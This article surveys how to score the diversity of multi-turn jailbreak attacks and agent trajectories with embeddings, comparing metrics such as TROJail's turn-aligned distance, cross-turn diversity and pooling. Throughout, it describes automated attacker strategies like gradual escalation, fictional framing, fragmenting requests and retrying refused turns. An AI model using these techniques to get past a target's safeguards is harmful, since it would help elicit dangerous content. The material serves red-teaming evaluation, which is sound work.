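# Measuring the diversity of multi-turn conversations and agent trajectories with embeddings

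## What a diversity score for conversations has to decide

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before someone else exploits them. For large language models, this mostly involves writing messages that might draw out a harmful answer, and researchers now use other language models to do much of the writing. Usually, an attacker model receives a harmful goal from a public list such as AdvBench or HarmBench and writes a message. The model being tested, called the target, answers it, and a judge model decides whether the answer fulfils the goal. The goal is the attack's intent, and the technique for reaching it, such as wrapping the request in a story, is its strategy.

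Multi-turn red teaming spreads one intent over several messages. The attacker may start with harmless messages and move gradually towards the goal, or hide pieces of it in ordinary conversation. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 10,389 multi-turn attacks, reports that six-turn attacks raised the success rate by up to 44.8% in the categories of harm where single messages succeeded least often. The single messages came from a different attacker model, so the number of turns may not explain the whole increase.

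Testers want these attacks to vary because an attacker that has found one working trick can repeat it a thousand times and achieve a high success rate with very poor coverage. Different targets have different weaknesses. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced *CoFiBreak*, a method for training varied multi-turn attackers, and found that GPT-5-mini was most vulnerable to requests framed as fiction, and Claude Opus 4.6 to requests that draw out instructions step by step. A tester who used only fictional framing would have overestimated Claude Opus 4.6's robustness. Developers also train models on the attacks that succeeded, and Tava (2026) argues in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* that a narrow set of attacks gives the defending model fewer kinds of failure to learn from. That seems plausible to me, but the experiment did not test it.

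The clearest evidence that variety helps comes from work on attackers. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) rewarded the attacker for writing messages unlike a set of reference attacks. The attacker became slightly less successful inside its training domain and somewhat more successful outside it. But with some settings, the same reward made training collapse, and the researchers could not explain why.

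Left alone, reinforcement learning tends to reduce diversity. In Tava's set-up, the attacker writes sixteen attacks on one intent, the judge marks each as a success or a failure, and the update makes successful wording more probable and failed wording less probable. The tenth copy of a successful attack earns the same reward as the first. Over 24 updates in one run, the share of first attempts that succeeded rose from 4% to 73%, while the share of near-duplicates rose from 4.5% to 21%. Tava credits the original observation to *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), where attacker and defender can exchange several messages per attempt. Tava's own runs cover only single messages.

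A follow-up paper, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause of the narrowing. Attacks that resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the rest, so repetition was rewarded more often. Attacks still narrowed when the defender was frozen, and they did so sooner. This suggests that the cause is rewarding only success, but each condition was run once and none changed the reward.

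### Embeddings and mean pairwise distance

Word overlap is one way to measure variety. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes the common version, SelfBLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a text shares with earlier texts. These counts can miss repetition in meaning. In Tava's follow-up, the overlap in three-word sequences between attacks on one intent barely changed during training, while a measure based on meaning fell by almost half.

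That second measure rests on embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that a model assigns to a text so that texts similar in meaning get nearby vectors. The model that produces it is the encoder. One encoder that Song and colleagues use in *CoFiBreak* returns 3,072 numbers per text. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$, the cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

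$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they stand at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Some papers halve it so that it runs from 0 to 1. The usual diversity score for a set of $n$ texts is the mean of this distance over all pairs:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(e_i, e_j)$$

Suppose an encoder with two-dimensional output maps "How do I bake bread?" to (1, 0), "Why won't my loaf rise?" to (0.96, 0.28) and "When does the museum open?" to (0, 1). Each vector has length 1, so the cosine of any two is their dot product.

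| Pair | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| bread, loaf | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| bread, museum | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| loaf, museum | 0.28 | 0.72 |

The mean is 1.76 / 3, or about 0.59 (0.29 if halved). If we drop the loaf question and send each of the other two messages twice, four of the six pairs have distance 1 and two have distance 0, so the mean rises to 0.67. The set with two distinct messages scores higher than the set with three because mean pairwise distance measures spread, not the number of distinct items.

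Real scores fall in a much narrower range. In the run described above, Tava's mean distance between attacks on one intent fell from 0.221 to 0.143, which counts as a large loss. Distance also varies with length. Before any training, the shortest third of pairs were 0.24 to 0.26 apart, and the longest third about 0.20. Conversations are longer than single prompts and vary more in length, so this effect is worth checking when scoring them.

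A diversity score does not have to use distances. *MultiBreak* (Song et al.) sorts conversations into 26 categories of harm and computes the normalised entropy of the shares, which is 1 when the conversations are spread evenly over the categories and 0 when they all fall into one. This score does not measure variety within a category, so forty rewordings of one attack score the same as forty different attacks in the same category.

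### What a conversation and an agent trajectory contain

A conversation of $T$ turns is a sequence $(q^1, r^1, \ldots, q^T, r^T)$, where $q^t$ is the attacker's message at turn $t$ and $r^t$ is the target's reply, written after seeing all the earlier messages. Each turn is one attacker message and one reply, so a five-turn attack contains ten messages.

Attackers differ in whether they adapt to the target's replies. The *CoFiBreak* attacker writes all its messages in advance from the intent alone, so it can use the same script on any target. Others, such as Crescendo, build each message on the target's last reply, so the target also affects how varied the attacks are. Some also delete a message that the target refused and try another, which leaves the failed attempt out of the finished transcript.

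An agent trajectory holds more kinds of text than a conversation. An agent is a model that can act through tools, such as a search engine or a calendar, and its trajectory is the ordered record of its messages, tool calls and tool results on one task. For example, an agent asked to arrange a meeting may first write some reasoning ("check both calendars"). It then calls the tool `search_calendar` with the person and the date as arguments. The tool returns a list of free slots, and the agent calls `send_invite` with one of them and reports to the user. A step is one action together with its result.

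These parts affect a comparison differently. Tool names come from a short fixed list, while arguments vary with the task. Results come from the environment, not the agent, and a single web page can outweigh everything the agent wrote. Reasoning may be missing from the record because some providers do not release it.

### Escalation paths

A conversation's escalation path is the ordered sequence of moves that takes it from its opening to the harmful request. In a harmless example, an assistant has instructions not to reveal the ending of a detective novel, and three users try to get it anyway.

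The first user asks about the author, then about the country house where the story is set, then which guests are still alive in the last chapter, and finally who did it. The second proposes a game, casts the assistant as the detective, and asks for the closing speech. The third asks the same kinds of questions as the first, in the same order, but about a different novel, set on a ship.

The first two users have the same intent but take different paths. The third takes the same path as the first on a different topic. A score that captures escalation should place the first conversation nearer to the third, while a score that mostly reflects topic will place it nearer to the second. Order also matters, because if the first user had asked about the surviving guests before the author, the same messages would have formed a different path.

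### Four choices behind every score

Anyone who scores the diversity of a set of conversations has to decide which text to include, what to use as the unit of comparison, how to combine the units, and which pairs to compare. Papers often cover some of these decisions in one line of an appendix.

The *CoFiBreak* evaluation embeds only what the attacker wrote, so two conversations with identical attacker messages have distance zero, even if one target refused throughout and the other complied. Including the replies would capture that difference but would also mix the target's habits into a score meant for the attacker. Another choice is which attacks to filter out. Tava discards attacks under 20 characters, attacks of 1,500 characters or more, and any that open with a refusal, because a broken message can be very different from its neighbours without being a useful attack.

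A diversity score can compare turns, whole transcripts, plans or sequences of actions, and one project may use several of these units. Song and colleagues embed the *CoFiBreak* attacker's messages as one joined text during training, but embed each message separately during evaluation.

The next decision is how to combine the turns. One can compute distances turn by turn and average them, or average each conversation's vectors first and compute a single distance, which discards the order of the turns. If the conversations differ in length, a turn-by-turn comparison also leaves some turns without a counterpart.

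The choice of which pairs to compare changes the meaning of the score most. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) compares turns within one conversation, so its score measures how much a conversation varies internally. An attacker that sent the same five dissimilar messages in every conversation would score high. Among scores that compare conversations, some pair only attempts at the same intent and others pair all conversations. With ten intents and ten attempts at each, pairing all conversations gives 4,950 pairs, of which 450 share an intent.

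A diversity score can also be limited to pairs of successful attacks. Tava's follow-up compared successful attacks with all valid ones at 72 updates, and the successful ones were closer together every time. In its newer runs, their mean distance was 0.70 to 0.93 times that of all valid attacks, so a paper that scores only successes will usually report less diversity for the same attacker than one that scores every valid attack.

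These choices can change both the scores and the ranking of methods. *SEMA* (2026) reports a diversity of 0.38 for its own attacker, which is trained on success alone, compared with 0.466 for *X-Teaming* (2025), where several models plan and run the attack together, and 0.288 for ActorAttack. Song and colleagues, using an encoder of the same family, measured 0.248 for X-Teaming, 0.135 for ActorAttack and 0.122 for SEMA, which puts SEMA last. Their distances are halved. If the *SEMA* paper's distances are not, halving its scores gives 0.233 for X-Teaming and 0.144 for ActorAttack, which explains most of the gap for those two, but SEMA's score is still 0.19. The most likely reason for SEMA's remaining gap is that the paper's figure pools 14 separately trained attackers, each with its own narrow style, whereas Song and colleagues tested one.

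Researchers have five main ways of turning a conversation or trajectory into something they can compare:

- Turn-aligned distance compares turn 1 with turn 1, turn 2 with turn 2 and so on, then averages the results, as in *TROJail* (2025).
- Pooling averages the vectors of all turns or steps into one vector per conversation or trajectory.
- Whole-transcript embedding passes the full text to the encoder in one piece, as far as the encoder's length limit allows.
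- Plan or summary embedding replaces the transcript with a shorter description, such as the persona, context and approach that *X-Teaming* writes down before an attack, or with strategy labels.
- Sequence and graph comparison treats a trajectory as an ordered list or network of actions and measures how far one differs from another, for instance by counting the edits that turn the first into the second.

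## Comparing conversations turn by turn

A conversation is already divided into messages, so the most direct method is turn-aligned distance, which compares two conversations one turn at a time.

The main practical reason to compare conversations turn by turn is that an encoder accepts a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a whole transcript can exceed that limit. In the *SEMA-Auto* evaluations, the encoder that scored diversity took 512 tokens, while most targets could use up to 1,000 per reply. One long reply could overflow that encoder, and a seven-turn transcript could be more than ten times too long for it. A single attacker message is much shorter and will usually fit. Song and colleagues, for example, cap the CoFiBreak attacker's whole script at 500 tokens, so five messages average at most 100 each.

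Comparing by turn also shows at which stage of an attack the attempts differ. Suppose twenty attempts at one intent open with the same question and then each go in a different direction. The distance will be close to 0 at turn 1 and large at later turns, which the average alone would not show. Each turn also counts equally, so one very long message can't dominate the comparison, as it might in a single embedding of the whole script.

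For attackers that send only one message, the calculation reduces to the ordinary mean pairwise distance. The same table can therefore include single-turn and multi-turn attackers, although their scores are based on different numbers of messages.

### The TROJail metric

The formula that Song and colleagues use comes from *TROJail*. It has three steps, with $d$ for the cosine distance:

$$D_{x,t} = \frac{1}{P_{x,t}}\sum_{i<j}\frac{d\big(e(x_{i,t}),\,e(x_{j,t})\big)}{2}, \qquad S_x = \frac{1}{T_x}\sum_{t=1}^{T_x} D_{x,t}, \qquad \text{Div} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} S_x$$

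Here $X$ is the set of intents, $T_x$ is the number of turns for intent $x$, and $n_{x,t}$ is the number of attempts at $x$ that reach turn $t$. These attempts form $P_{x,t} = n_{x,t}(n_{x,t}-1)/2$ pairs. The attacker's message at turn $t$ of attempt $i$ is $x_{i,t}$, and $e$ is the encoder. TROJail used MiniLMv2, and Song and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, another small MiniLM encoder.

The first step takes half the distance between two attempts' messages at turn $t$ and averages it over every pair of attempts that reached that turn. The second step averages over turns, and the third averages over intents. Ten attempts at one intent make 45 pairs, so if all ten run for five turns, that intent's score averages 225 distances. The encoder never receives the target's replies.

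Because of the halving, a score of 0.25 means an average cosine of 0.5 between same-numbered messages, and a score of 0.10 means an average cosine of 0.8.

Song and colleagues applied the formula to ten attackers, with ten attempts per intent. ADV-LLM, Jailbreak-R1 and AutoDAN-Turbo send a single message. GOAT is a multi-turn attacker in which a general-purpose language model picks from a list of strategies.

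| Attacker | Turns | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoFiBreak | several | 0.274 | 0.253 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | one | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| X-Teaming | several | 0.267 | 0.248 |
| GOAT | several | 0.266 | 0.242 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | one | 0.254 | 0.213 |
| TROJail | several | 0.243 | 0.219 |
| Crescendo | several | 0.221 | 0.201 |
| ActorAttack | several | 0.162 | 0.135 |
| SEMA | several | 0.103 | 0.122 |
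| ADV-LLM | one | 0.068 | 0.079 |

TROJail scores well above ActorAttack and somewhat below X-Teaming. It is roughly level with Jailbreak-R1, which scores higher on AdvBench and lower on HarmBench. That is a respectable result for an attacker that isn't rewarded for variety. According to *SEMA-Auto*, TROJail is rewarded for a harmful final reply, for avoiding refusals and for steering the replies towards the goal. Song and colleagues retrained TROJail for this comparison, with Qwen2.5-3B as the attacker, so the original might score differently. The top four attackers on AdvBench are within 0.01 of each other, and the table has no error bars, so I wouldn't read much into their order. Song and colleagues prefer a variant of the measure that first removes the intent from the embeddings, and it moves TROJail up to first or second place.

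X-Teaming's lead over ActorAttack hardly depends on comparing by turn. The turn-by-turn comparison on HarmBench gives X-Teaming a score 1.8 times as high as ActorAttack's, and *SEMA*, which scores whole attacks, gives it a score 1.6 times as high.

Song and colleagues ran ablations on 30 HarmBench intents with five attempts each. The full CoFiBreak attacker scored 0.259, close to its 0.253 on all 159 intents, so the score seems fairly stable when the sample shrinks. Removing the reward for distance between embeddings during training lowered the score to 0.177. Removing the reward for using neglected strategies lowered it only to 0.235, even though that reward carried the larger weight. This suggests that the score depends more on wording and framing than on named strategies, though one would expect an embedding-based reward to have the larger effect on an embedding-based score.

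The highest score in the ablations, 0.321, came from an attacker that was rewarded for diversity even when its attacks failed. Its success rate on the first attempt was 41.3%, versus 66.7% for the full version. A high turn-aligned score can therefore come partly from attacks that don't work.

### Distance between the turns of one conversation

*SEMA-Auto* also embeds each attacker message separately, but it compares the messages of one conversation with each other. For a conversation $O$ with $T \geq 2$ attacker messages, its cross-turn diversity is

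$$C(O) = \binom{T}{2}^{-1}\sum_{j<k} d(\mathbf{e}_j, \mathbf{e}_k)$$

where $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the embedding of message $t$. The encoder is all-MiniLM-L12-v2, with a limit of 512 tokens per message, and there is no division by two. An attacker's score against one target is the mean over its conversations.

The measure shows whether a multi-turn attacker changes its approach or just repeats one framing until the target gives in. *SEMA-Auto* reports that its untrained attacker tended to send almost the same prompt repeatedly within a session.

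They scored eleven attackers against five targets. Four are new here. Jigsaw Puzzle splits a request into fragments and sends one per turn, and FITD makes each message only slightly riskier than the one before. CoA (Chain of Attack) revises its plan in response to the replies, and TRACE is trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over the five targets and the mean number of attacker messages on AdvBench.

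| Attacker | Mean turns | Cross-turn diversity, AdvBench | Cross-turn diversity, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw Puzzle | 10.4 | 0.809 | 0.815 |
| CoA | 2.7 | 0.591 | 0.572 |
| Crescendo | 5.0 | 0.427 | 0.396 |
| ActorAttack | 5.0 | 0.414 | 0.398 |
| GOAT | 10.0 | 0.387 | 0.348 |
| SEMA-Auto | 2.7 | 0.362 | 0.325 |
| X-Teaming | 3.1 | 0.341 | 0.330 |
| TROJail | 7.8 | 0.310 | 0.272 |
| TRACE | 4.0 | 0.297 | 0.247 |
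| SEMA | 7.0 | 0.218 | 0.222 |
| FITD | 9.6 | 0.213 | 0.218 |

This score needs careful interpretation even as a measure of movement within a conversation. Jigsaw Puzzle scores highest because its fragments are a few characters long and carry little meaning, so the encoder places them far apart. *SEMA-Auto* acknowledges this. FITD scores lowest because it is designed to escalate in small steps. The formula also ignores order, so shuffling a conversation's messages doesn't change its score.

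Conversations with a single attacker message have no pairs, so the average omits them. For attackers that stop once they succeed, the omitted conversations are the quickest successes. TRACE averaged 2.0 turns against Qwen2.5-3B on AdvBench, so the average probably omits many of its conversations.

Neither a high nor a low cross-turn score shows how varied a set of conversations is, because no term in the formula involves two conversations. For example, an attacker could write a new message for each conversation and repeat it five times within that conversation. The set's cross-turn diversity would be 0, although the messages might vary widely between conversations.

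Real attackers also rank differently on the two measures. Crescendo and ActorAttack have the highest cross-turn diversity among the six multi-turn attackers that both teams scored, but they rank fourth and fifth on turn-aligned distance. Halving the cross-turn scores puts both measures on the same scale. Two messages within one ActorAttack conversation on AdvBench are then about 0.21 apart, while same-numbered messages from two attempts at one intent are 0.16 apart. For X-Teaming the figures are 0.17 and 0.27. So ActorAttack's messages seem to vary more within a conversation than between attempts, while X-Teaming's seem to vary more between attempts. The two teams used different encoders and ran the attackers separately, so small gaps between these figures mean little.

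### Conversations of unequal length

Turn-aligned distance works best when every conversation has the same number of turns. SEMA always sends seven messages and ActorAttack five, but attackers that stop on success produce conversations of widely varying length. In the *SEMA-Auto* runs on AdvBench, TROJail averaged 4.6 turns against Qwen2.5-3B and 9.6 against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with a limit of ten. Length depends on how hard the target is to break, so the same attacker's diversity score covers different turns for different targets.

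At each turn, the formula compares only the attempts that reached that turn. Suppose an attacker makes three attempts at one intent. Attempts A and B run for four turns, and attempt C succeeds after two. The distances below are invented and already halved.

| Turn | Attempts still running | Pairs | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 3 | 0.10 |
| 2 | A, B, C | 3 | 0.20 |
| 3 | A, B | 1 | 0.40 |
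| 4 | A, B | 1 | 0.50 |

The score is the mean of the last column, 0.30. Three quarters of it comes from a single pair, A and B, at turns 3 and 4. The imbalance grows with more attempts. Ten attempts give 45 pairs at turn 1. If only three attempts reach turn 5, there are three pairs at that turn, and each counts fifteen times as much as a pair at turn 1.

Other ways of averaging seem equally defensible but give quite different scores. Weighting each turn by its number of pairs gives 0.225. Averaging each pair over the turns that both attempts contain, and then averaging the pairs, gives 0.20. Cutting every conversation to the length of the shortest gives 0.15, half the original score. None of these methods counts the difference in length itself, although a tester might well consider a two-turn attack and a four-turn attack different for that reason alone.

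The formula also divides by zero when only one conversation reaches a turn. If B stopped after turn 3, for example, only A would reach turn 4, so $P_{x,t}$ would be 0. Skipping that turn gives a score of 0.23, and counting its distance as zero gives 0.18. That gap is larger than the one between TROJail and X-Teaming in Song and colleagues' table. Publishing the mean distance and number of attempts at each turn would take little space and would let readers see how much a score depends on a few long conversations.

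The attempts that reach the later turns are also a biased sample, because those that succeeded early have already ended. Tava found that successful single-message attacks resemble each other more than unsuccessful ones do. If that holds for conversations, the attempts still running at turn 5 will be more varied than the full set, and the later turns will raise the diversity score. The later turns could also lower the score, because an attacker may run out of new approaches and start repeating itself.

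Conversation length may also skew comparisons between attackers. Song and colleagues capped X-Teaming at three turns, so its score covers at most three positions, while Jailbreak-R1's covers one. If attackers generally vary more in their later messages than in their openings, these scores favour attackers with longer conversations. The published averages don't show whether later messages vary more.

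### Missing replies and extra turns

Song and colleagues give each attacker one diversity score for all targets because they treat diversity as a property of the attacker alone. That is right for attackers that write the whole script in advance, but attackers that read the target's replies score differently against different targets. In *SEMA-Auto*, TROJail's cross-turn diversity on AdvBench ranged from 0.269 against Qwen2.5-3B to 0.380 against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and FITD's ranged from 0.152 against GPT-4o to 0.271 against Qwen2.5-3B. Song and colleagues' Crescendo attacker wrote its messages in conversation with GPT-4.1, so its score describes only Crescendo against GPT-4.1.

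Each turn's embedding could cover the reply as well as the attacker's message. But long replies would bring back the length problem that comparing by turn was meant to avoid. Refusals also tend to be worded alike, so including them would probably make failed attempts look more similar, even when the attacks were different.

Matching messages by turn number is also fragile. If one conversation has an extra opening question, all its later messages shift by a turn, and two conversations that follow the same path appear to differ at every turn. Such turns are common enough to matter. When Song and colleagues use a judge to label strategies, they instruct it that turns which only set the scene or build rapport often use none. In an example they annotate, the judge finds no strategy in the second of five turns.

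The cross-turn scores give a rough estimate of the error. If two conversations are identical except that one has an extra opening turn, the metric compares each message with its neighbour. For Crescendo on AdvBench, two messages from one conversation are about 0.21 apart on average on the halved scale, and two separate attempts at one intent score 0.22. The extra turn could therefore make the two conversations look nearly as different as two independent attempts, though 0.21 may be too high because neighbouring messages are probably closer than the average pair.

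## Averaging the vectors of turns or steps into one

Pooling handles conversations of unequal length by averaging each one's message embeddings into a single vector. A three-turn attack and a ten-turn attack then have vectors of the same size, so they can be compared using all their turns, without pairing turns.

The encoder processes one message at a time, so its length limit rarely matters. Once each conversation is a single vector, any diversity method designed for single prompts works unchanged, including mean pairwise distance, clustering and picking the items farthest apart.

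Averaging also reduces the effect of extra turns. Compared turn by turn, a five-turn Crescendo conversation and a copy with one extra opening message are about 0.21 apart on the halved scale. If messages within a conversation are as similar as the *SEMA-Auto* figures for Crescendo suggest, averaging puts the two only about 0.005 apart, because the extra message is one of six. However, averaging discards the order of the messages, which matters for escalation paths.

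### Ways of averaging

The plain mean gives every message or step the same weight. With $\mathbf{e}_t$ for the embedding of message $t$ and $T$ for the number of messages, it is

$$\mathbf{m} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{e}_t$$

A length-weighted mean gives long messages more influence. If message $t$ has $n_t$ tokens, it is

$$\mathbf{m}_{\text{len}} = \frac{\sum_{t} n_t\,\mathbf{e}_t}{\sum_{t} n_t}$$

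Researchers can accidentally weight turns by length. Many encoders first compute a vector for every token, and averaging all the token vectors of a conversation gives a 160-token message 16 times the weight of a 10-token one.

A recency-weighted mean favours later messages. Sanders, Strzalkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Progression-Aware Autonomous Dialogue Agent*, used one to estimate whether a conversation was heading towards its goal, which in their data was a donation to a children's charity. Their reasoning was that people may start with small talk and only later get to the point. The weights depend on a parameter $\beta$:

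$$\mathbf{m}_{\text{rec}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\mathbf{e}_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\frac{t-1}{T-1}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T}\exp\left(\beta\,\frac{s-1}{T-1}\right)}$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is the plain mean. The table shows the weights for an invented conversation of four messages.

| Message | Tokens | Plain | Length-weighted | Recency, β = 0.3 | Recency, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
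| 1 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 160 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

Sanders and colleagues tried several settings and chose $\beta = 0.3$, which is close to equal weighting. Their dialogues had about 20 messages, so the last message got 5.8% of the weight and the first got 4.3%. The model built on this average predicted outcomes with a mean error of 1.37, compared with 0.95 to 0.99 for RoBERTa language models they fine-tuned on the outcomes. We can't infer much about the weighting from that comparison, because the two kinds of model differ in many other ways.

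Strong recency weighting seems a poor choice for scoring the diversity of attacks. An escalating conversation reaches its harmful request near the end, where attempts at the same intent are probably most alike. Giving those last messages more weight makes the score depend more on the intent.

### Averaging each speaker separately

The fourth variant averages each speaker's tokens separately and then adds the results. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dial2vec*, proposed it for dialogues between two people. If $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the vector of token $i$, $N_r$ the number of tokens from speaker $r$ and $R$ the number of speakers, then

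$$\mathbf{m}_{\text{spk}} = \sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{i\,\in\, r}\mathbf{h}_i$$

Averaging each speaker's vectors first, and then averaging across speakers, keeps a talkative speaker from dominating the result. Dial2vec's encoder reads the whole dialogue in one pass before any averaging, so its 512-token limit still applies to the whole dialogue.

Liu and colleagues trained their encoder to distinguish real dialogues from ones in which they had replaced one speaker's lines with lines from other dialogues. They compared the two ways of averaging on six datasets in which every dialogue has a topic label, such as hotel booking. Purity is the share of dialogues that match the most common label in their cluster. Spearman's correlation measures whether dialogues on the same topic have higher cosine similarity. Mean average precision (MAP) measures how high dialogues on the same topic rank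 when one dialogue serves as a search query.

| Measure | Average over all tokens | Average per speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | 83.69 | 83.97 |
| Spearman's correlation (× 100) | 47.93 | 48.19 |
| MAP | 76.39 | 76.73 |

Per-speaker pooling scored higher on all three measures, but by at most 0.34 points, and the paper gives no error margins. Dial2vec as a whole beat the strongest earlier methods by 8.7, 9.0 and 13.8 points, so the choice of encoder mattered at least thirty times as much as the choice of average. Averaging only one speaker's tokens worked nearly as well, with a purity of 83.27 for the person who started the conversation and 82.21 for the other.

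These results are from 2022 and cover short dialogues, averaging 82 to 182 words across the test sets. The difference could be larger in red teaming, where the two sides write very different amounts. If an attacker sends 100 tokens and the target replies with 1,000, averaging over all tokens gives the target 91% of the weight, while per-speaker pooling gives each side about half.

### Adding the spread and a few single steps

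A mean doesn't show how much the steps vary around it. An agent that repeats one kind of action and an agent that alternates between two very different kinds can have similar averages. Statistics pooling, which comes from speaker recognition, therefore adds the standard deviation of each dimension $k$:

$$s_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(e_{t,k} - m_k\right)^2}$$

Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, add three single steps as well, so that the vector keeps some information about order. They join five vectors end to end:

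$$\mathbf{z} = \left[\,\mathbf{m};\ \mathbf{s};\ \mathbf{e}_{\text{first}};\ \mathbf{e}_{\text{middle}};\ \mathbf{e}_{\text{last}}\,\right]$$

If every step embedding has length 1, the three single steps carry three quarters of the total weight under cosine distance, however long the trajectory is. This is because each single step has a squared length of 1, and the mean and standard deviation have a combined squared length of 1. In a 45-step trajectory, the other 42 steps affect only the remaining quarter.

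Giving the last step so much weight can also hide differences in the earlier steps. In AgentClinic, a benchmark where an agent interviews a simulated patient, the last step contains the diagnosis that determines whether the agent succeeded. Two trajectories that reach the same diagnosis could look alike even if the interviews were quite different.

### A test against full sequences of steps

Ayyad and colleagues tested their recipe alongside a method that kept the full sequence of steps. Developers of coding agents rerun large benchmarks after every change, so the researchers looked for a small subset of tasks whose success rate would match the full benchmark's. They used 31,779 trajectories from 58 runs.

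They cleaned the text of each trajectory, then joined each action and its result into one string and embedded it with Nomic Embed v1.5. This encoder accepts up to 8,192 tokens, and they set it to return a vector of 768 numbers per step. The pooled version represents each trajectory with five of these vectors, or 3,840 numbers in total. The unpooled version keeps a matrix with one row of 768 numbers per step, in the original order.

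To choose a subset, they grouped tasks by how often earlier runs had solved them and applied one of five selection rules within each group. The best rule picked the tasks whose trajectories were closest to the group's average. They tried each rule with both versions, for a total of ten configurations.

The paper reports that the pooled version matched or outperformed the full sequences, though its discussion limits this to "most configurations". Its main results table lists only the pooled versions, so the size of the advantage is unknown and may well be close to zero. In one exception, when the researchers stopped grouping tasks by past results, the best of twenty configurations used full sequences, although its error was 30% to 37% higher than that of the complete pooled method.

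The pooled vectors seem to carry useful information. The table shows how average error changed when the researchers picked the tasks closest to each group's average instead of drawing at random from the same groups. A negative number is an improvement.

| Subset size | Same agent, different models | Different agent frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −8.4% | −5.7% |
| 10% | −11.4% | −3.1% |
| 20% | −2.8% | +1.6% |
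| 30% | −7.0% | +3.2% |

At the 10% size, the pooled method also beat nearly all random draws on 20.4% of the sampled test suites in the first setting and 30.7% in the second, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance.

This is still weak support for using pooled vectors to measure diversity, because the best rule picks typical trajectories, whereas a diversity score depends on how far apart the trajectories are. The selection rule closest to a diversity score repeatedly picks the trajectory farthest from those already chosen. It cut the error by 2.3% at the 5% size and raised it by 1.4% at the 10% size when the models changed. This result isn't evidence against pooling either, because a widely spread subset isn't necessarily representative.

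### Pooling after a trained transformer

Another option is to train a model that adjusts the step vectors before averaging them. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) did this to predict whether an agent's attempt at a task would succeed. They ran each of three models 50 times per task on the benchmarks τ²-Bench (customer service), BFCLv3 (function calling) and AgentClinic, and kept only tasks with both successes and failures.

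Their model, Precog-RM, works in four stages:

1. The encoder text-embedding-3-large turns each action and each observation into its own vector of 3,072 numbers.
2. A learned projection shrinks each vector to 128 numbers, and a small transformer with two layers updates every vector in light of the others.
3. The plain mean of the updated vectors represents the attempt.
4. For a new task, the model averages the vectors of a few known successes and a few known failures, and classifies a new attempt by which of the two averages is closer.

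The untrained baseline skips the second stage and averages the original embeddings. The researchers tested it with a classifier that picks the nearer class average and with a support vector machine, which can draw a curved boundary. The scores below are AUROCs averaged over the three agent models. AUROC is the probability that a random success ranks above a random failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

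| Benchmark | Labelled attempts per outcome | Precog-RM | Plain mean, nearest average | Plain mean, curved boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 1 | 0.871 | 0.743 | 0.751 |
| τ²-Bench | 8 | 0.926 | 0.855 | 0.874 |
| BFCLv3 | 1 | 0.840 | 0.724 | 0.729 |
| BFCLv3 | 8 | 0.885 | 0.830 | 0.840 |
| AgentClinic | 1 | 0.713 | 0.645 | 0.651 |
| AgentClinic | 8 | 0.805 | 0.750 | 0.765 |

Training helped most when labels were scarce. With about 33 labelled attempts per task, the plain mean with a curved decision boundary came close to Precog-RM. It beat Precog-RM in two of the nine combinations of benchmark and model, including GPT-5-mini on BFCLv3, where it scored 0.927 against 0.873.

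Most of the gain seems to come from the trained transformer. In a smaller experiment on τ²-Bench, the full model scored 0.906. Removing the transformer and keeping only the learned projection and the averaging lowered this to 0.803, and a transformer with random weights scored 0.826. Giving the model each step's position lowered the score to 0.814. Each variant was trained only once, but the two main drops reappeared when the researchers trained on all the benchmarks and models together.

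Gill and colleagues left out the agents' reasoning because it added nothing for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, the only one of their models that exposes its reasoning. On τ²-Bench, the AUROC for that model was 0.910 with actions and observations, 0.886 with reasoning alone, and 0.906 with all three. Including the reasoning may still help with attacks where the plan appears mainly there.

Precog-RM would probably make a poor diversity measure as it stands. Its training places attempts with the same outcome close together, so two successful attacks that used different strategies could end up near each other. It also transfers badly. On AgentClinic, versions trained on the other benchmarks scored 0.617 to 0.623, below the 0.678 of a transformer with random weights. A red team would need labelled attempts from its own domain, and would also have to train the model to separate strategies instead of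 predicting outcomes.

### What averaging does to long trajectories

Agent trajectories contain a lot of routine text, and the more often it appears, the more it influences the average. In the trajectories that Ayyad and colleagues embedded, the label `execute_bash:` occurred 79,431 times and `interpreter:` 73,076 times. The researchers removed such labels before embedding and replaced random identifiers, such as temporary paths, with placeholders. None of their 76 configurations embeds the raw text, so the experiment doesn't show how much this cleaning mattered.

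Averaging could hide large differences between trajectories. Suppose two trajectories have ten steps each. Eight steps in each are the same routine command, and the other two are specific to that trajectory, with embeddings orthogonal to those of all other steps. The cosine distance between a specific step in one trajectory and a specific step in the other is 1, but the distance between the two averages is only 0.03.

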